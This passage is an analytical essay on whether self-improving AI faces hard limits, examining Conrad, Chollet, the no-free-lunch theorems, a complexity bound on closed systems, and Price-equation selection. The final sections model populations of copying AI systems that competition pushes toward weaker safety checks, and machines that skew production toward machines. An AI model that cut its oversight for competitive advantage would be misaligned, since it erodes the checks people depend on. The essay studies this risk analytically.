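Michael Conrad argued in *The Price of Programmability* (1988) that no computing system can be fully programmable, efficient and adaptable at once.

To program a machine directly, an engineer needs parts that do the same thing whatever their neighbours are doing, so the design has to suppress most interactions, which wastes physical resources. For example, a thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, but if each part may interact with only four others, the machine uses 2,000 of those pairs, or 0.4 per cent. Programmable machines also tend to be fragile, since a small change to a program often has a large effect. This makes them less suited to blind variation, which works best when small changes have small effects. A programmable machine can simulate a more adaptable one, but the simulation takes extra computation.

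Neural networks fit this account quite well. A slight change to one weight usually changes the output slightly, so training can proceed in small steps. But the networks run on ordinary programmable chips, which perform huge numbers of separate calculations to simulate connections that act directly in a brain.

Conrad's trade-off does not set how much efficiency a system must lose, and an inefficient system may still be very capable. A system can also divide the work, with programmable code in one part, an adaptable network in another and specialized chips for whatever it does most often. Foresight changes the trade-off too. Conrad wanted small changes to have small effects because mutation is blind, but an editor that understands a program can make a large change safely, as programmers do every day. The trade-off therefore seems to limit how efficiently a self-modifying system could adapt,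 rather than whether it could.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

The AI researcher François Chollet disputed Good's conclusion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, environment and culture as well as its brain, so improving the brain alone would soon run into limits set by the other three. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably do badly, and much of what people can do depends on tools and knowledge outside their heads. He also pointed out that no individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own.

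Chollet's argument requires that a system's surroundings cap, or nearly cap, what it can achieve, and that the system cannot improve those surroundings quickly. Suppose a system's achievement equals the lower of two numbers, 5 for its brain and 6 for its surroundings. Raising the brain from 5 to 50 then raises achievement only from 5 to 6. If achievement is instead the product of the two numbers, the same change multiplies it by ten.

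Results from coding agents support the point about surroundings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better with an evolved scaffold than with the original one, although its weights were the same. But agents had written the better scaffold, so AI systems can already improve some of what surrounds them. Software is easier to change than physical equipment, though, and a system that needs a new particle accelerator has to wait for somebody to build it.

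Chollet's point that one person cannot design a better brain applies less well to AI, because a trained model starts with much of civilization's written knowledge and its owner can run thousands of copies. The best reply to Chollet is that a chimpanzee raised among people does not become a scientist, so the brain matters as well as its surroundings. Nobody has measured how much more a better brain could achieve in the world as it is.

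Chollet also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They proved that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

An example with three designs shows why. If each can either work or fail, there are eight possible worlds, and whichever design you test first works in four of them. If it fails, four worlds remain, and each of the other designs works in two of them, so the first result doesn't help you choose which to try next.

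Now suppose that designs 1 and 2 are so similar that they always work or fail together. If 1 fails, 2 will fail too, so you should test 3, which works in one of the two remaining worlds. A method that uses the similarity does better than one that does not. The real world has many such regularities, so the theorems allow one mind to be better than another at nearly every problem either will face.

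The theorems show that no method is best for every conceivable problem, so a perfectly general intelligence in that sense is impossible. They also mean that a system can't become a better learner without assumptions about the problems it will meet. But they don't cap intelligence at or near the human level, and they don't determine how quickly a system could improve on problems that have a pattern.

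### Must superhuman intelligence be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both surprising and learnable, and they claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended. If a system surpasses people at a wide range of tasks, those tasks should include science, so it would keep making discoveries that surprise people but that people can learn from.

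The claim is plausible if "superhuman" includes continuing discovery, but then it is nearly true by definition. If a system with a fixed design outperformed every expert at every task people perform today, its solutions might amaze people for ten years and then become familiar. It would then no longer be open-ended, but it would still be superhuman at those tasks. Another system might make discoveries that no person could follow. It would fail the learnability test for human observers, but that would hardly make it less intelligent.

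Open-endedness may still be necessary in practice for building such systems. A model cannot copy a human solution to a problem people have never solved, so the system has to generate and test something new. This is a reason for some exploration beyond human data, but not for endless exploration.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, make a more formal claim. They conclude that open-ended intelligence cannot consist of optimization within one fixed representation. Their main theorem concerns a closed system with a fixed description, a fixed computable rule and a fixed starting state. Let K(Hₙ) be the length of the shortest program that produces the system's history up to stage n. Anyone who has the rule, the starting state and the number n can reproduce that history, so

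K(Hₙ) ≤ K(rule, start) + 2 log₂ n + constant

Hegelich and colleagues then assume that every stage adds at least c bits of information that no program could have derived from the earlier stages:

K(Hₙ) ≥ K(H₀) + cn

The second quantity grows linearly and the first only logarithmically, so a closed system cannot satisfy both forever. The limit can be very distant. If describing the system takes a billion bits and each stage adds 100, the contradiction appears after about ten million stages.

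The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on its assumption. A system that renamed itself by tossing coins would satisfy that assumption, because nobody can compress a long random record, but it would not be creative. A closed system might also prove useful new theorems for centuries without adding any information in this sense, since they all follow from the same axioms.

The theorem also doesn't establish the conclusion about representation, because its limit depends on where information comes from, not on whether the representation is fixed. A system that keeps one notation but receives new data from outside is not closed, and Hegelich and colleagues list outside information among the ways to escape the limit. They also list changes to the system's language and rules, but if the original program computes those changes without outside help, the same bound applies however often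 the system rewrites itself. A fixed programming language can also describe any other programming language through an interpreter.

Hegelich and colleagues accept that a finite group of such systems would face the same limit, and suggest a shared external memory of unlimited size. Unlimited memory removes the need to repeat an earlier state, but it does not supply new information. A program that writes the digits of π on an endless tape never has to repeat a state, but its entire output follows from a few lines of code. A self-modifying intelligence therefore needs contact with a world it cannot fully predict, which is much the same practical lesson as that of the limited environment.

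### When planners form a population

A single system that plans its own changes could avoid many of evolution's difficulties, but a large number of such systems might not. Whether or not they can plan, they form an evolving population if they differ from one another, their copies resemble them, and some leave more copies than others.

An equation published by George Price in 1970 separates the effects of selection and planning. Let z be some trait, w the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ the average number of copies. The change in the average trait is

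Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its copies, including any change the system makes on purpose. E is the average over all the original systems.

Suppose half the systems use 20 per cent of their computing power for safety checks and leave one copy each. The other half use 10 per cent and leave three copies each, perhaps because they finish jobs sooner and more customers want them. Every system deliberately raises its copies' share by one percentage point, and the originals then shut down. The new population has one system at 21 per cent for every three at 11, so the average share falls from 15 to 13.5 per cent even though every copy is more careful than its original. In the equation, selection contributes −2.5 points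 and planning +1.

The members might foresee this and still be unable to prevent it. A system that put more resources into checks would only reduce its own share of the next generation, much as a tree that stayed short would end up in the shade. Stopping the decline would take an enforceable agreement among nearly all the systems.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a related danger in an economic model. Profit-maximizing firms use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of AI itself. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can then displace machines that produce efficiently. Ely and Szentes find that the transparency of the AI is crucial to how far market competition can correct this. The model does not show that such selection is already under way.

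*The Selfish Machine* considers whether superior intelligences might want to dominate because natural selection shaped them or their designers. Human designers did evolve, but that does not mean their machines will compete as organisms do. Whether they do depends more on who decides which systems to copy, and on what those systems did to be chosen.

Unlike organisms, digital systems can protect themselves by copying themselves exactly and checking the result. If one authority controlled all copying and allowed no untested variants, selection would have almost no variation to act on, but improvements would also be harder to discover. A less tightly controlled population could explore more designs, but its members would again face competition between improvements, dependence on what others had already built, and rivals that improved as fast as they did.
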